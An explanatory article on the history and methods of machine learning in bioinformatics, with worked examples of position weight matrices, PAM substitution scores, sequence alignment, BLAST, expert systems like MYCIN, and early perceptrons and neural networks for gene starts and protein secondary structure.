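# Machine learning in bioinformatics and how it differs from generative AI

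## What bioinformatics, machine learning and generative AI are

Bioinformatics is the use of computers to store, compare and interpret biological data, especially DNA and protein sequences. Machine learning is a set of methods for setting a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, by fitting the model to example data rather than having a programmer choose them. Biologists have applied machine learning to sequences since 1982, forty years before ChatGPT popularized the term "generative AI" for systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. News reports now use "AI" for a program that predicts a protein's shape, a program that designs a new protein and a chatbot that answers questions about proteins. These programs work differently, and their results need different kinds of checking.

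### DNA, genes and proteins

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Each strand has a partner on which A always pairs with T and C with G, so either strand determines the other. According to Costa's *Using artificial intelligence for genomic research*, the human genome, the full set of a person's DNA, has around 3 billion of these base pairs.

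A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into a related molecule, RNA, and in most cases translates into a protein. In most human genes, segments called exons alternate with segments called introns. The cell keeps the exons and cuts the introns out of the RNA copy in a step called splicing. It then reads the remaining RNA three letters at a time. Nearly every triplet stands for one of twenty amino acids, which the cell joins into a chain to make the protein. The human gene PHEX, for example, has 22 exons and encodes a protein of 749 amino acids (Ma, Vega-Warner and colleagues, 2015, *Whole Exome Sequencing Reveals Novel PHEX Splice Site Mutations*). A computer can therefore also represent a protein as a string of letters, using one letter for each of the twenty amino acids.

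In the cell, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as which molecules it binds and which reactions it speeds up. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape, but working out the shape from that order alone was for decades one of the hardest problems in the field.

The signals that mark genes in DNA rarely have one exact sequence. For the bacterium *E. coli*, *The Effect of an Alternate Start Codon on Heterologous Expression* cites a count of 4,288 reading frames (stretches that can code for a protein), of which 82% began with ATG, 14.3% with GTG and 3% with TTG. A hand-written rule that looked only for ATG would miss almost one gene in five, but one that accepted all three triplets would pick out many places where no gene begins. Such unreliable signals are one reason biologists turned to statistics.

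### A field and a set of methods

Hogeweg (2011), in *The Roots of Bioinformatics in Theoretical Biology*, dates the word "bioinformatics" to 1970, when Hogeweg and Ben Hesper adopted it for "the study of informatic processes in biotic systems", meaning how living things gather, store and use information. Sequence data multiplied in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade most people used the word for the computational analysis of those data. Ouzounis (2026), in *The total eclipse of bioinformatics*, lists sequence alignment, protein structure prediction and the building of databases among the field's first tasks. Ouzounis also argues that biology has since absorbed the field so thoroughly that the name may fall out of use.

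Bioinformatics and machine learning overlap, but neither is a branch of the other. Bioinformatics is the study of a particular subject, while machine learning is a set of methods that people apply to almost any subject, including problems outside biology such as spam filtering.

Much everyday bioinformatics involves no machine learning. Sequencing machines commonly produce millions of short fragments, or reads, and software then finds where each one belongs on a reference genome. Ma and colleagues mapped 50.9 million reads of 101 letters each while looking for the cause of an inherited form of rickets in an Indian family. In its basic form, read mapping is string matching. The software looks for the place where the letters agree best, using rules that programmers have set.

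Researchers use machine learning to find splice sites, the borders between exons and introns. *Features generated for computational splice-site prediction correspond to functional elements* describes a method trained on sequences around true and false splice sites. The method learned positive or negative weights for short patterns of letters from these sequences, so nobody had to set the weights in advance.

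Tarca, Carey and colleagues (2007), in *Machine Learning and Its Applications to Biology*, call this supervised learning, because every example comes with its correct label. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the method groups them by similarity.

Researchers fit a model to a set of examples called the training set. A model with many parameters can overfit, meaning that it fits chance features of those examples that do not recur in new data. Its error rate on the training set is then misleadingly low, so researchers keep some examples back as a test set and judge the model on those alone. *An Introduction to Machine Learning Approaches for Biomedical Research* gives 60–75% of the examples as a common share for training. Tarca and colleagues point out that biologists often have too few samples to set any aside, and recommend cross-validation, in which samples take turns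 being used for training and testing. In its most extreme form, researchers with 50 samples train the model 50 times, each time on 49 of them, and test it on the one left out.

### Predictive and generative models

A predictive model takes an input x, such as a stretch of DNA, and returns a label y, such as "splice site" or "not a splice site". The output can also be a number or a structure. A probabilistic predictive model estimates p(y|x), the probability of the label given the sequence.

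A generative model, in the technical sense, describes how the data are distributed. It estimates p(x), the probability of each possible sequence, or p(x|y), the probability of each sequence among those with a given label, y. Sampling from the model can produce new sequences, with more probable sequences appearing more often.

Bayes' rule links the two:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the label is before seeing the sequence, and p(x) is how common the sequence is overall. A generative model for each label, combined with how common each label is, can therefore be used to predict a sequence's label. But p(y|x) alone cannot be used to generate sequences, because it does not specify how common each sequence is.

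In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan compared a matched pair of simple methods. Logistic regression, a discriminative model, fits p(y|x) directly. Naive Bayes, a generative model, estimates p(x|y) by counting, one feature at a time, and then applies Bayes' rule. With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, and usually fewer. But the number of examples it needs to get near its best performance can grow in proportion to the number of features, while for naive Bayes, under certain conditions, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. The generative method can therefore predict better when examples are scarce, as they often are in biology.

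### One table that classifies and generates

The last three letters of a human intron serve as an example. Ma and colleagues counted the letters around the splice sites of all annotated human exons and found that the third letter from the end of the intron is C in 64.3% of cases, T in 28.7%, A in 6.3% and G in 0.8%. *Protein-to-genome alignment with miniprot* estimates that the final two letters are AG in 99.81% of human sites. The table below rounds these figures and gives each of the very rare letters an illustrative probability of 0.001, because a zero would rule out any letter missing from the examples. The number in brackets is a log-odds score, which is the base-2 logarithm of the letter's probability at a real site divided by its probability in background DNA, here 0.25 for every letter.

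| Letter | Third from end | Second from end | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 (−2.06) | 0.997 (+2.00) | 0.001 (−7.97) |
| C | 0.64 (+1.36) | 0.001 (−7.97) | 0.001 (−7.97) |
| G | 0.01 (−4.64) | 0.001 (−7.97) | 0.997 (+2.00) |
| T | 0.29 (+0.21) | 0.001 (−7.97) | 0.001 (−7.97) |

Biologists call such a table of scores a position weight matrix. A candidate's score is the sum of the entries for its letters. CAG scores about 5.35, which means these letters are about 41 times as likely at the end of an intron as in background DNA. AAG scores about 1.9, and CAC about −4.6.

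A candidate can have a high score and still be unlikely to be a real site. Ruan and Stormo (2017) make this point in *Inherent limitations of probabilistic models for protein-DNA binding specificity* about the same kind of table for transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and regulate genes. The table gives the probability of a sequence among the bound sites, but people usually want the probability that a given sequence is bound. Bayes' rule converts the first probability into the second. Ma and colleagues worked with about 206,000 distinct intron ends, or roughly one for every 29,000 possible positions on two strands of 3 billion letters each. Multiplying p(CAG|site), which is 0.64, by 1/29,000 and dividing by the overall frequency of CAG, about 1/64, gives 0.0014, so only about one CAG in 700 ends an intron. A candidate would need a score near 15 to reach even odds. Each position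 in the table can add at most 2, so a useful table has to cover at least eight positions. The alignment program Exonerate uses about ten.

The same table, unchanged, can also generate sequences. To choose the first letter, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes C if it falls below 0.64, T if it falls between 0.64 and 0.93, A between 0.93 and 0.99, and G above that. It then does the same for the other two columns. A thousand rounds will give around 636 copies of CAG, 288 of TAG, 60 of AAG and 10 of GAG, plus a few other triplets. All 64 possible triplets already occur in nature, but a table for a site of twenty letters would soon produce sequences that no genome contains. Larger models work on the same principle, including hidden Markov models, which can also allow for inserted and missing letters, and recent protein language models and diffusion models.

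The table is also a crude model. It treats every position as independent of the others, and the probabilities can be misleading even when the positions are independent in the underlying chemistry. In a simulation by Ruan and Stormo, the same change of letter lowered the chance that a protein would bind from 0.95 to 0.79 in one sequence and from 0.62 to 0.23 in another, although it changed the binding energy by the same amount in both.

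### Two senses of "generative"

Journalists would not call that table generative AI. Ronge, Maier and Rathgeber, in *Defining Generative Artificial Intelligence*, trace this mismatch to the separate histories of "generative model" and "generative AI". Statisticians and computer scientists have long used "generative model" for a model of how data are distributed, whether or not anyone draws new examples from it. "Generative AI" came largely from outside the technical literature. The phrase does not occur in the papers that introduced the main image generators, or in the 2017 paper behind today's language models, and few people searched for it online before the second half of 2022. The public uses it for multipurpose systems that make text, images or sound and that laypeople can operate in plain language.

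A single model can both predict and create. The intron table does both, and so does a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Costa explains that a large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The popular distinction that older machine learning predicts while generative AI creates is therefore reasonable as an introduction, but it does not accurately describe how the models work. Costa uses roughly this distinction on a public education page of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genome research centre.

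A system can be generative in either sense without being generative in the other. ELIZA, the chat program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, produced conversation on request, but it used hand-written rules and did not model any distribution. The opposite case is version 3 of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Version 2 has no generative model in the technical sense, but version 3 includes a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a structure. Some press reports accordingly called it generative AI, though its purpose is still prediction, since users supply the molecules and want the correct structure back. Ronge and colleagues add that working biologists see little difference in kind between the versions, because both give them structures they did not have before. Their evidence is thin, consisting of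 some personal communications and a few phrases from published papers, but the claim fits their broader finding that no purely technical definition matches how people use the term.

### Three questions to ask of any system

Since the labels are unreliable, it is more useful to ask three things about each system:

- Did its parameters come from data?
- What does it output?
- How do people check the output?

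A program's parameters can come partly from data. Miniprot, a program that aligns proteins to genomes, penalizes unusual intron ends. Its documentation derives a penalty of about 20 for an intron that ends in AC from the frequencies in human data, but the final program uses a short list of fixed whole numbers that someone wrote by hand after looking at data: 0 for CAG or TAG, 8 for AAG or GAG, and 21 for AC.

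A model's output may be a label, a score, a structure, a new sequence or a paragraph of English, and the way to check it depends largely on its type. Researchers can usually check a predicted label against the correct answer in a test set kept out of training. They have no such answer for a newly generated sequence. They can compare it with known sequences, but to find out whether it works they have to make the molecule and test it. A chatbot's paragraph may contain a dozen claims, each of which needs its own check.

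Even a simple score can need checking in a laboratory. In the family with rickets, Ma and colleagues found that one intron of PHEX ended in AAG, where healthy people have CAG. In the table above, that change lowers the score from 5.35 to 1.9, which is suspicious but still positive, and about 6% of normal introns have an A in that position. The researchers therefore extracted RNA from a patient's cells to see how the cells had spliced it. They found a transcript that lacked exons 10 to 14 and was absent from the control samples.

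## Sequence comparison and expert systems, 1962 to 1990

The first computer programs for biological sequences worked on proteins, because chemists could sequence proteins well before they could sequence DNA. The usual chemical method, Edman degradation, removes and identifies one amino acid at a time from the end of a chain. The reaction never runs to completion, so the signal blurs. *A brief history of bioinformatics* (Gauthier, Vincent and colleagues) puts the theoretical limit at 50 to 60 amino acids per run. Chemists therefore cut a long protein into fragments with one enzyme, cut a second sample at different places with another, and worked out the original order from the overlaps. By 1962 they had finished, or nearly finished, about six proteins.

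### Assembling and collecting proteins

Margaret Dayhoff and Robert Ledley wrote a program called COMPROTEIN to work out a protein's sequence from overlapping fragments. Dayhoff was a chemist who had used punched-card machines for her doctoral work, and Ledley was a dentist turned physicist. Their paper appeared in volume 22 of the *AFIPS Conference Proceedings*, for the 1962 Fall Joint Computer Conference. Its simplest example is a protein of five amino acids, A to E. One enzyme gives the fragments AB, CD and E, and the other gives BC and DE. BC links AB to CD, and DE links CD to E, so the protein is ABCDE.

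With real data, chemists often knew which amino acids a fragment contained but not their order. COMPROTEIN first looked for fragments that shared an unusual group of amino acids. If a chain of 150 amino acids has five lysines and four phenylalanines, the chance that a second lysine–phenylalanine pair occurs somewhere is roughly 4 × 3/150, or 8%. Two fragments that contain the pair probably come from the same place, so the program merged them. When fewer than about 20 pieces remained, it listed every way each unused fragment could lie across them, discarded the combinations that contradicted one another, and printed all the remaining sequences.

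Dayhoff and Ledley tested COMPROTEIN on ribonuclease, a protein of 124 amino acids whose sequence chemists already knew. Watkins-Dulaney, in *A Brief History of Bioinformatics Software*, writes that the program solved in minutes what had taken scientists months. But the AFIPS paper describes a hypothetical breakdown of the protein into more than eighty fragments, so the test checked the program's logic, not its ability to handle laboratory errors. Strasser (2010), in *Collecting, Comparing, and Computing Sequences*, found that the program had no visible impact on how biochemists sequenced proteins. Many had no access to a computer or could not program one, and some disliked the idea of using one.

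COMPROTEIN did not learn anything from examples. Its authors wrote the rules, and the program applied them to one protein at a time.

In 1965 Dayhoff, Richard Eck and two collaborators published the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*, the first computer-based collection of sequences. The book had just under 100 pages and covered around 70 proteins by Strasser's count, or 65 according to Gauthier and colleagues. The group kept the sequences on punched cards, which it used both to print the book and as input for the analysis programs. To save computer memory, it replaced the three-letter names of the amino acids with the single letters that biologists still use. Dayhoff complained that almost every published sequence had typographical errors, so compiling the book meant re-examining the experimental evidence. Biochemists were glad to have the book but had little regard for the work of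 compiling it. When Dayhoff applied to join the American biochemists' society, John Edsall replied that the *Atlas* hardly met the requirement that members do research of their own.

Early biology relied on these machines less than people might assume. *The Roots of Bioinformatics in Protein Evolution* (Doolittle, 2010) lists family relationships that biochemists discovered in the 1950s and 1960s without needing a computer, such as the one between the two kinds of chain in haemoglobin, which are 45% identical. The collection made it possible to count on a scale that nobody would attempt by eye.

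### Counting substitutions: the PAM matrices

Two related proteins may differ at most positions. Some of those differences are still evidence that the proteins are related, because certain amino acids replace each other far more often than others do during evolution. Dayhoff, Schwartz and Orcutt measured these substitution frequencies in *A Model of Evolutionary Change in Proteins* (1978).

Margaret Dayhoff and her colleagues took 71 groups of closely related proteins, in which sequences differed at fewer than 15% of their positions. For each group they drew a family tree and inferred the ancestral sequences at its branching points. They counted 1,572 amino acid replacements along the branches of these trees, and called them accepted point mutations (PAMs) because they had survived natural selection. Aspartic acid and glutamic acid, which are chemically very similar, replaced each other most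 often, 83 times. Of the 190 possible pairs of amino acids, 35 never replaced each other.

They also calculated how readily each amino acid changes into any other, by dividing its number of changes by its exposure to mutation. With alanine set at 100, asparagine scored 134 and tryptophan 18. They combined the two sets of figures into a 20 by 20 table of probabilities for one PAM, a small step of evolution in which one position in a hundred changes. Over that step, tryptophan stays unchanged with probability 0.9976 and asparagine with probability 0.9822.

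For longer periods they multiplied the table by itself. After 250 steps, only about one amino acid in five is still the same. They had to extrapolate because proteins this different are hard to align, and substitutions can't be counted without a reliable alignment. The method assumes that evolution over a long period is the same as evolution over a short period repeated many times, and any error in the counts of rare substitutions carries over into the final table.

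The last step turns probabilities into log-odds scores:

S(i,j) = 10 × log₁₀( M(i,j) / f(i) )

M(i,j) is the probability that amino acid j has become i after the chosen period, and f(i) is the overall frequency of i. The ratio compares the probability of finding i opposite j in a related protein with the probability of finding it there by chance. For tryptophan opposite tryptophan at 250 PAMs, M is 0.55 and f is 0.010, so the ratio is 55. Its base-10 logarithm is 1.74, which is multiplied by 10 and rounded to give a score of 17. In the base-2 units of the intron table in the previous section, the score would be about 5.8.

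A mismatch can also score above zero. After 250 PAMs, 20% of methionines have become leucines. Leucine makes up 8.5% of amino acids, so the ratio is 2.35 and the score is 4. To compare two whole proteins, a program adds the scores along their length.

By the definition used here, this is a very simple kind of machine learning, since every number in the matrix comes from example data. Dayhoff and colleagues called it a model of evolution. It is also a generative model in the technical sense, and they explained how to use it as one. For each amino acid in a protein, a computer uses the probabilities in the matching column to choose at random whether it stays the same or is replaced by another, much as with the intron table. The result is a mutant protein that may never have existed. They wanted these sequences for testing other methods, such as programs that draw evolutionary trees.

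### Aligning two sequences

Before scoring two sequences, researchers must decide which letters to compare. If one protein has lost an amino acid, every letter after that point is misaligned unless a gap is left in its place. A method for placing these gaps appeared in 1970, the year Hogeweg and Hesper coined the word "bioinformatics".

In *A General Method Applicable to the Search for Similarities*, Needleman and Wunsch (1970) wrote one sequence along the top of a grid and the other down the side. Every possible alignment is a path through the grid. A diagonal step pairs two letters, and a horizontal or vertical step puts a letter opposite a gap.

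Gauthier and colleagues illustrate the method with the sequences ATCG and ATG, scoring 5 for a match, −4 for a mismatch and −1 for a gap. The grid below uses the same scores but also penalizes gaps at the ends, which they do not penalize.

| | Start | A | T | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| A | −1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| T | −2 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| G | −3 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 14 |

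The first row and column contain only gaps, so they fall by 1 at each step. Every other cell takes the largest of three numbers:

- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they do not
- the cell to the left, minus 1
- the cell above, minus 1

The cell for A against A, for example, holds the largest of 0 + 5, −1 − 1 and −1 − 1, which is 5. The cell for T against C holds the largest of 4 − 4, 10 − 1 and 3 − 1, which is 9. The bottom-right cell holds the score of the best complete alignment, 14.

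To recover the alignment itself, the program walks back from that cell to the start, each time returning to the cell that supplied the winning number. Here it goes from 14 diagonally to 9, left to 10, diagonally to 5 and diagonally to 0. The one leftward step puts the C opposite a gap:

```
A T C G
A T – G
```

Needleman and Wunsch filled their grid from the opposite corner and searched a whole row and column at each step, but the principle is the same. The best path to a cell is a best path to an earlier cell plus one more step, so the program only needs to keep the best path to each cell. Computer scientists call this dynamic programming. The small grid above has 129 paths, but filling in its twelve cells is enough to find the best one. For two proteins of 150 amino acids, the grid has 22,500 cells, and the number of paths through it has more than a hundred digits.

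Any two sequences have a best alignment, even if they have nothing in common. Needleman and Wunsch therefore shuffled the letters of one protein ten times and aligned each shuffled version with the other protein. With one point per identical pair and a penalty of one per gap, human beta-haemoglobin and whale myoglobin, both oxygen-binding proteins, scored 38. The shuffled versions averaged 27.8, nearly five standard deviations lower. Ribonuclease and lysozyme, which nobody expected to be related, scored 23, while their shuffled versions averaged 22. Needleman and Wunsch acknowledged that ten shuffles is a small sample, but the results for the two pairs differ widely.

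The method's parameters are the scores and the gap penalty, but it has no procedure for fitting them. Needleman and Wunsch chose seven sets of values by hand and reported the results for each. A user can substitute PAM scores, which are estimated from data, but the algorithm still only searches for the best alignment under the scores it is given.

### Searching a database with BLAST

Filling in a grid for every sequence in a growing database was slow. BLAST, which Stephen Altschul and four colleagues published in 1990, avoids most of that work by searching without a grid. It looks for local alignments, which are stretches that match well inside sequences that may otherwise differ. It starts with short stretches that match very well, on the assumption that a good local alignment almost always contains one.

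If a protein query contains the three letters WYV (tryptophan, tyrosine, valine), BLAST lists all the three-letter words that score above some threshold against them. The GPM, a website for protein researchers, provides a copy of the PAM250 matrix in which WYV scores 17 + 10 + 4 = 31 against itself. WFV scores 28, because phenylalanine (F) often replaces tyrosine. With a threshold of 20, only 49 of the 8,000 possible words qualify. BLAST makes such a list for every position in the query and then scans the database for exact occurrences of the listed words, which a computer can do very quickly.

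Each occurrence is a seed. If the query reads AWYVK and a database protein reads GWFVR, the seed WFV contributes 28. BLAST extends it to the right, where lysine against arginine adds 3, and to the left, where alanine against glycine adds 1, for a total of 32. It continues in both directions until the running score has dropped a set amount below the best so far, and keeps the stretch with the highest total. Most of the database never produces a seed, so it takes almost no computation to search. BLAST was about ten times as fast as existing programs of similar sensitivity, according to the 1990 paper.

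Needleman–Wunsch always finds the best alignment for the chosen scores. BLAST is faster, but it can miss a relationship between sequences if no short stretch scores high enough to start from. Its first version also did not allow gaps within a match.

BLAST replaced the shuffling test with a formula. The number of matches with score S or better that chance alone should produce is

E = K × m × n × e^(−λS)

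where m is the length of the query and n that of the database. K and λ follow from the scoring matrix and the frequencies of the amino acids. Doubling the database doubles E, so the same score becomes less convincing in a larger collection.

BLAST does not change with use, so two people who submit the same query with the same settings to the same database get the same answer. Its scoring matrix does come from data, and Altschul (1991) calls the choice of matrix central to protein comparison. From 1994, biologists went further with profile models, which fit a separate set of scores to each protein family.

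### The programs called artificial intelligence

Meanwhile, researchers at Stanford University were building programs that they called artificial intelligence. Most were expert systems, which apply rules that programmers get by interviewing specialists.

The first expert system, DENDRAL, began in 1965 as a program to identify molecules from their mass spectra. A mass spectrum records the masses of the charged fragments produced when an instrument breaks up a molecule. DENDRAL used hand-written rules to infer which groups of atoms the molecule had to contain and which it could not. It then generated all the structures that met those conditions, predicted a spectrum for each, and compared it with the real one. One rule recognized ketones, in which a carbon–oxygen group of mass 28 sits between two carbon chains. Breaking a ketone on one side of that group gives a fragment that includes it, and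 breaking it on the other side gives another. The group is counted in both fragments, so their masses add up to 28 more than the mass of the whole molecule. Butanone, for example, has a mass of 72, and its fragments of 43 and 57 add up to 100.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed during the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred rules. One of them, in paraphrase, runs:

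> IF the organism is Gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The program worked backwards from the conclusion it needed. To identify the organism, it looked up the rules that could identify it, then the rules that could establish their conditions, and it prompted the doctor only when no rule could supply the answer. The 0.6 is a "certainty factor", a specialist's judgement of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If a second rule supported *Bacteroides* with 0.7, MYCIN combined the two as 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88. Doctors could also ask to see the rules behind a conclusion, which isn't possible with a table of 400 probabilities.

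Victor Yu and colleagues reported a blinded evaluation of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. They assembled ten treatment plans for each of ten meningitis cases. One plan came from MYCIN, five from infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, and one each from a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from outside Stanford judged every plan without knowing its origin, so each source received 80 verdicts.

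The judges found MYCIN's plan acceptable in 52 of the 80 verdicts, or 65%. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, the treatments actually given 57.5%, and the student 30%. MYCIN's plans covered every treatable organism. Its lead over the best specialist was only two verdicts across ten cases, too little to call it better. The results suggest that it did about as well as the specialists on this one disease. Scores were low partly because the judges disagreed with one another about treatment. The cases were already over, so the study could not measure whether following MYCIN's advice would have helped anyone.

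No hospital used MYCIN routinely, for reasons that had little to do with its score. It ran on a large shared research computer of a kind few hospitals could afford. It had no link to patients' records, so a doctor had to type in every finding during a session that could last half an hour. Its rules covered only a few kinds of infection. It was also unclear who would be responsible for a mistake.

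MOLGEN, begun in the mid-1970s, applied the same approach to planning experiments in molecular genetics. Mark Stefik's version started from an abstract plan and filled in the details while tracking how each choice limited the others. For example, if a ring of DNA had to carry a gene into a bacterium, the choice of ring limited which bacteria and enzymes could be used. Stefik demonstrated it on one main problem, getting bacteria to produce rat insulin. Biologists made more use of a by-product, the sequence-analysis programs that the group offered to outside laboratories over a computer network.

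The Stanford groups called their work artificial intelligence. The DENDRAL team published a long series of papers under the heading "Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Inference", and Stefik described MOLGEN in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Dayhoff and Ledley had called COMPROTEIN a program "to aid" the chemist, and Needleman and Wunsch called theirs a "computer adaptable method". In *Early bioinformatics*, Ouzounis and Valencia (2003) list twenty publications that shaped their view of the field, including Needleman–Wunsch alignment, BLAST and a 1978 work by Dayhoff. They describe only one, a 1987 paper on protein structure, as artificial intelligence.

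Programs built on hand-written rules were usually called AI, and statistical methods were not. The 0.6 for *Bacteroides* in MYCIN, an AI program, was a specialist's opinion, whereas the 0.55 for tryptophan, from the study of protein evolution, was based on 1,572 counted replacements. This difference in method does not fully explain the label, however. COMPROTEIN and DENDRAL both reconstructed a molecule from its fragments by listing candidates and discarding those that did not fit, yet only DENDRAL was known as AI. Meta-DENDRAL, an offshoot from the 1970s, was also known as AI, even though it learned new rules from example spectra. The label seems to have depended at least partly on which research community a program came from.

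## The first classifiers trained on DNA and protein sequences, 1982 to 1993

The perceptron dates from the 1950s, when researchers trying to model perception in the brain built devices that learned to recognize patterns from examples. In *Artificial intelligence and knowledge based systems in molecular biology*, Fox and Rawlings (1994) recall that it fell out of favour after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that it could not learn some important kinds of pattern. In *Use of the 'Perceptron' algorithm to distinguish translational initiation sites*, Stormo, Schneider and colleagues (1982) nevertheless used the perceptron to find the places in *E. coli* RNA where the cell starts to make a protein.

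### A perceptron for the starts of genes

A ribosome, which builds proteins, has to attach to the RNA copy of a gene at the right place. Stormo and colleagues had a library of over 78,000 letters of messenger RNA, in which the usual start triplet, ATG (AUG in RNA), would appear about 1,200 times by chance. They knew of 124 real starts. Ribosomes also recognize the Shine–Dalgarno region, a short stretch just before the start, but its letters vary from gene to gene. The group had already tried to describe real starts with hand-written rules.

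A perceptron works on numbers, so the researchers wrote each base as four digits: A as 1000, C as 0100, G as 0010 and T as 0001. A window of 101 bases becomes 404 digits, each with its own weight. The program adds the weights of the digits that are 1 and predicts a start if the total is above a threshold of zero.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2004) explain in *Techniques for Recognition of Translation Initiation Sites* why it is better to encode each base with four digits, even though two are enough to tell the four letters apart. Suppose A is 00, C is 01, G is 10 and T is 11, with weights u and v for the two digits. The letters then score 0, v, u and u + v. The scores of A and T add up to u + v, and so do those of C and G, so no choice of weights can put both A and T above a threshold and both C and G below it. Four digits solve this problem by giving each letter its own weight. A perceptron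 still can't learn a rule that depends on a combination of positions, such as "the first two letters are the same", because it only adds up a separate contribution from each position.

Training starts from arbitrary weights and goes through the examples one at a time:

- If the prediction is right, leave the weights alone.
- If a real start scores too low, add its digits to the weights.
- If a non-start scores too high, subtract its digits from the weights.

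A small example uses a window of three letters, with all the weights at zero. The first sequence, ATG, is a real start. It scores 0, which is too low, so the weights for A in first place, T in second place and G in third place each go up to 1. The next sequence, ATC, is not a start. It scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which is too high, so the weights for A in first place and T in second place go back to 0, and the weight for C in third place goes down to −1. Now ATG scores 1 and ATC scores −1, and both predictions are right. The only nonzero weights are for the third letter, the only place where the two sequences differ. If any set of weights can separate the two kinds of sequence, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps.

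The perceptron's finished weights have the same layout as the intron table in the first section, and a program uses them in the same way. But they come from correcting mistakes on real and false sites rather than from counting letters at real sites. Because the weights are not probabilities, the perceptron is a purely predictive model and cannot generate new examples of gene starts.

Stormo and colleagues trained the perceptron on the 124 known starts and 167 other sites, using windows of 51, 71 and 101 bases. Chan's *Machine Learning in Molecular Biology Sequence Analysis* (1991) reports that the perceptron with the 51-base window never separated the two groups, while the other two identified all 124 starts. The largest weights were for the start triplet and the Shine–Dalgarno region, as a biologist would expect.

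Success on the training examples means little because the widest window has 404 weights for only 291 examples. A perceptron with that many weights could probably have separated the examples even if their labels had been shuffled. This may be part of the reason the longer windows did better. The search of the whole library is stronger evidence, since nearly all of its 78,000 positions were absent from the training set. The weights distinguished the known starts from the other positions better than the group's own rules did, and could also find starts in sequences outside the training set.

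### Predicting the local shape of proteins

The next well-known application was to proteins. A folded protein chain forms corkscrews called alpha helices and flat arrangements called beta sheets, joined by less regular stretches called coil. Biologists call this the secondary structure. It is a useful step towards the full shape, though it does not give the position of every atom.

In *Predicting the Secondary Structure of Globular Proteins Using Neural Network Models*, Qian and Sejnowski (1988) adapted NETtalk, a neural network trained to convert written English into speech sounds. Their version took a protein's amino acid sequence and labeled each amino acid as helix, sheet or coil.

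The network took 13 neighbouring amino acids as input and predicted the structure at the middle one. As with the bases in 1982, each position had one digit per possible letter, with 21 letters for the twenty amino acids and a spacer that filled the gaps between proteins. A layer of 40 "hidden" units connected these 273 inputs to the three outputs. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which it passes on to the outputs. Unlike a perceptron, a network like this can learn that two amino acids matter only in combination.

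The perceptron's update rule does not apply to hidden units, because the training examples include no correct outputs for them. Qian and Sejnowski instead used backpropagation, which had become popular two years earlier. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error at the outputs, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error.

They had 106 proteins of known structure. They set aside 15, with 3,520 amino acids in total, as a test set and trained on the rest. The table gives the share of amino acids that each method assigned to the right class.

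| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Chou–Fasman (1978) | 50 |
| Lim (1974) | 50 |
| Robson and colleagues (1978) | 53 |
| Answering "coil" every time | 54.7 |
| Network with no hidden units | 62.5 |
| Network with 40 hidden units | 62.7 |
| Two networks in series | 64.3 |

The second network in the last row took the first network's predictions as input and revised them, for example by removing a helix only one amino acid long.

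The improvement looks smaller beside the "coil" row, which is the score of a program that always answers "coil", calculated from the composition of the test set. The best network beat that program by less than ten points. All three older methods scored below it, although their scores come from a different set of proteins. Percentages are a poor measure when one class is so common. Qian and Sejnowski also reported correlation coefficients, which give no credit for a constant answer. For helices, the coefficient was 0.31 for the best older method and 0.41 for the two networks in series.

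To check that the gain did not come only from having more data, they retrained their networks on 22 of the 25 proteins that Robson's group had used. In this comparison, the fairest in the paper, the networks scored 61.9% on ten other proteins, against 51.2% for Robson's method.

Qian and Sejnowski were unusually careful to test their network on proteins unrelated to those it had trained on. Proteins from the same family tend to have the same structure, so training on one makes it easier to predict another. When they deliberately tested on relatives of the training proteins, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 74.4%. However, they also checked accuracy on the test set during training and kept the weights that did best on it. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training process, so the 64.3% is probably a little too high.

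### Why accuracy stopped near 70%

With enough training, the network with hidden units reached 95% on its training set, but its test score stayed near 62% because it had overfit to individual proteins. The hidden units added almost nothing that carried over to new proteins, so the useful part of the network was in effect a perceptron with three outputs.

An advantage of that simpler network was that people could interpret its weights. Proline, for instance, counted strongly against a helix, while alanine, leucine and methionine counted in favour. Larger networks were harder to interpret. Fox and Rawlings saw this as a weakness of the whole approach, since weights spread across a network have no obvious biological meaning.

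More data seemed unlikely to help, because accuracy had almost levelled off as the training set grew. Qian and Sejnowski attributed this to the window, which covered only 13 amino acids. In a beta sheet, strands from distant parts of the chain can lie side by side, and a window that short can't include both. To estimate the effect, they invented artificial proteins whose structure followed known local rules, then made 30% of that structure random. Networks trained on these proteins developed a pattern of weights similar to that of networks trained on real ones. From this resemblance, they estimated that local methods could reach an accuracy of about 70% at most. The argument was indirect, but other groups reached the same limit. Hunter reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Molecular Biology* that the programs presented at a 1990 meeting scored between 60% and almost 70%.

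In 1993, Burkhard Rost and Chris Sander raised accuracy to slightly above 70% by changing the input. Their paper, *Prediction of Protein Secondary Structure at Better than 70% Accuracy*, describes how they aligned a family of related proteins and gave the network the frequency of each amino acid at each position. Where Qian and Sejnowski would have entered 1 for leucine and 0 for every other amino acid, Rost and Sander might enter 0.6 for leucine, 0.3 for isoleucine and 0.1 for valine.

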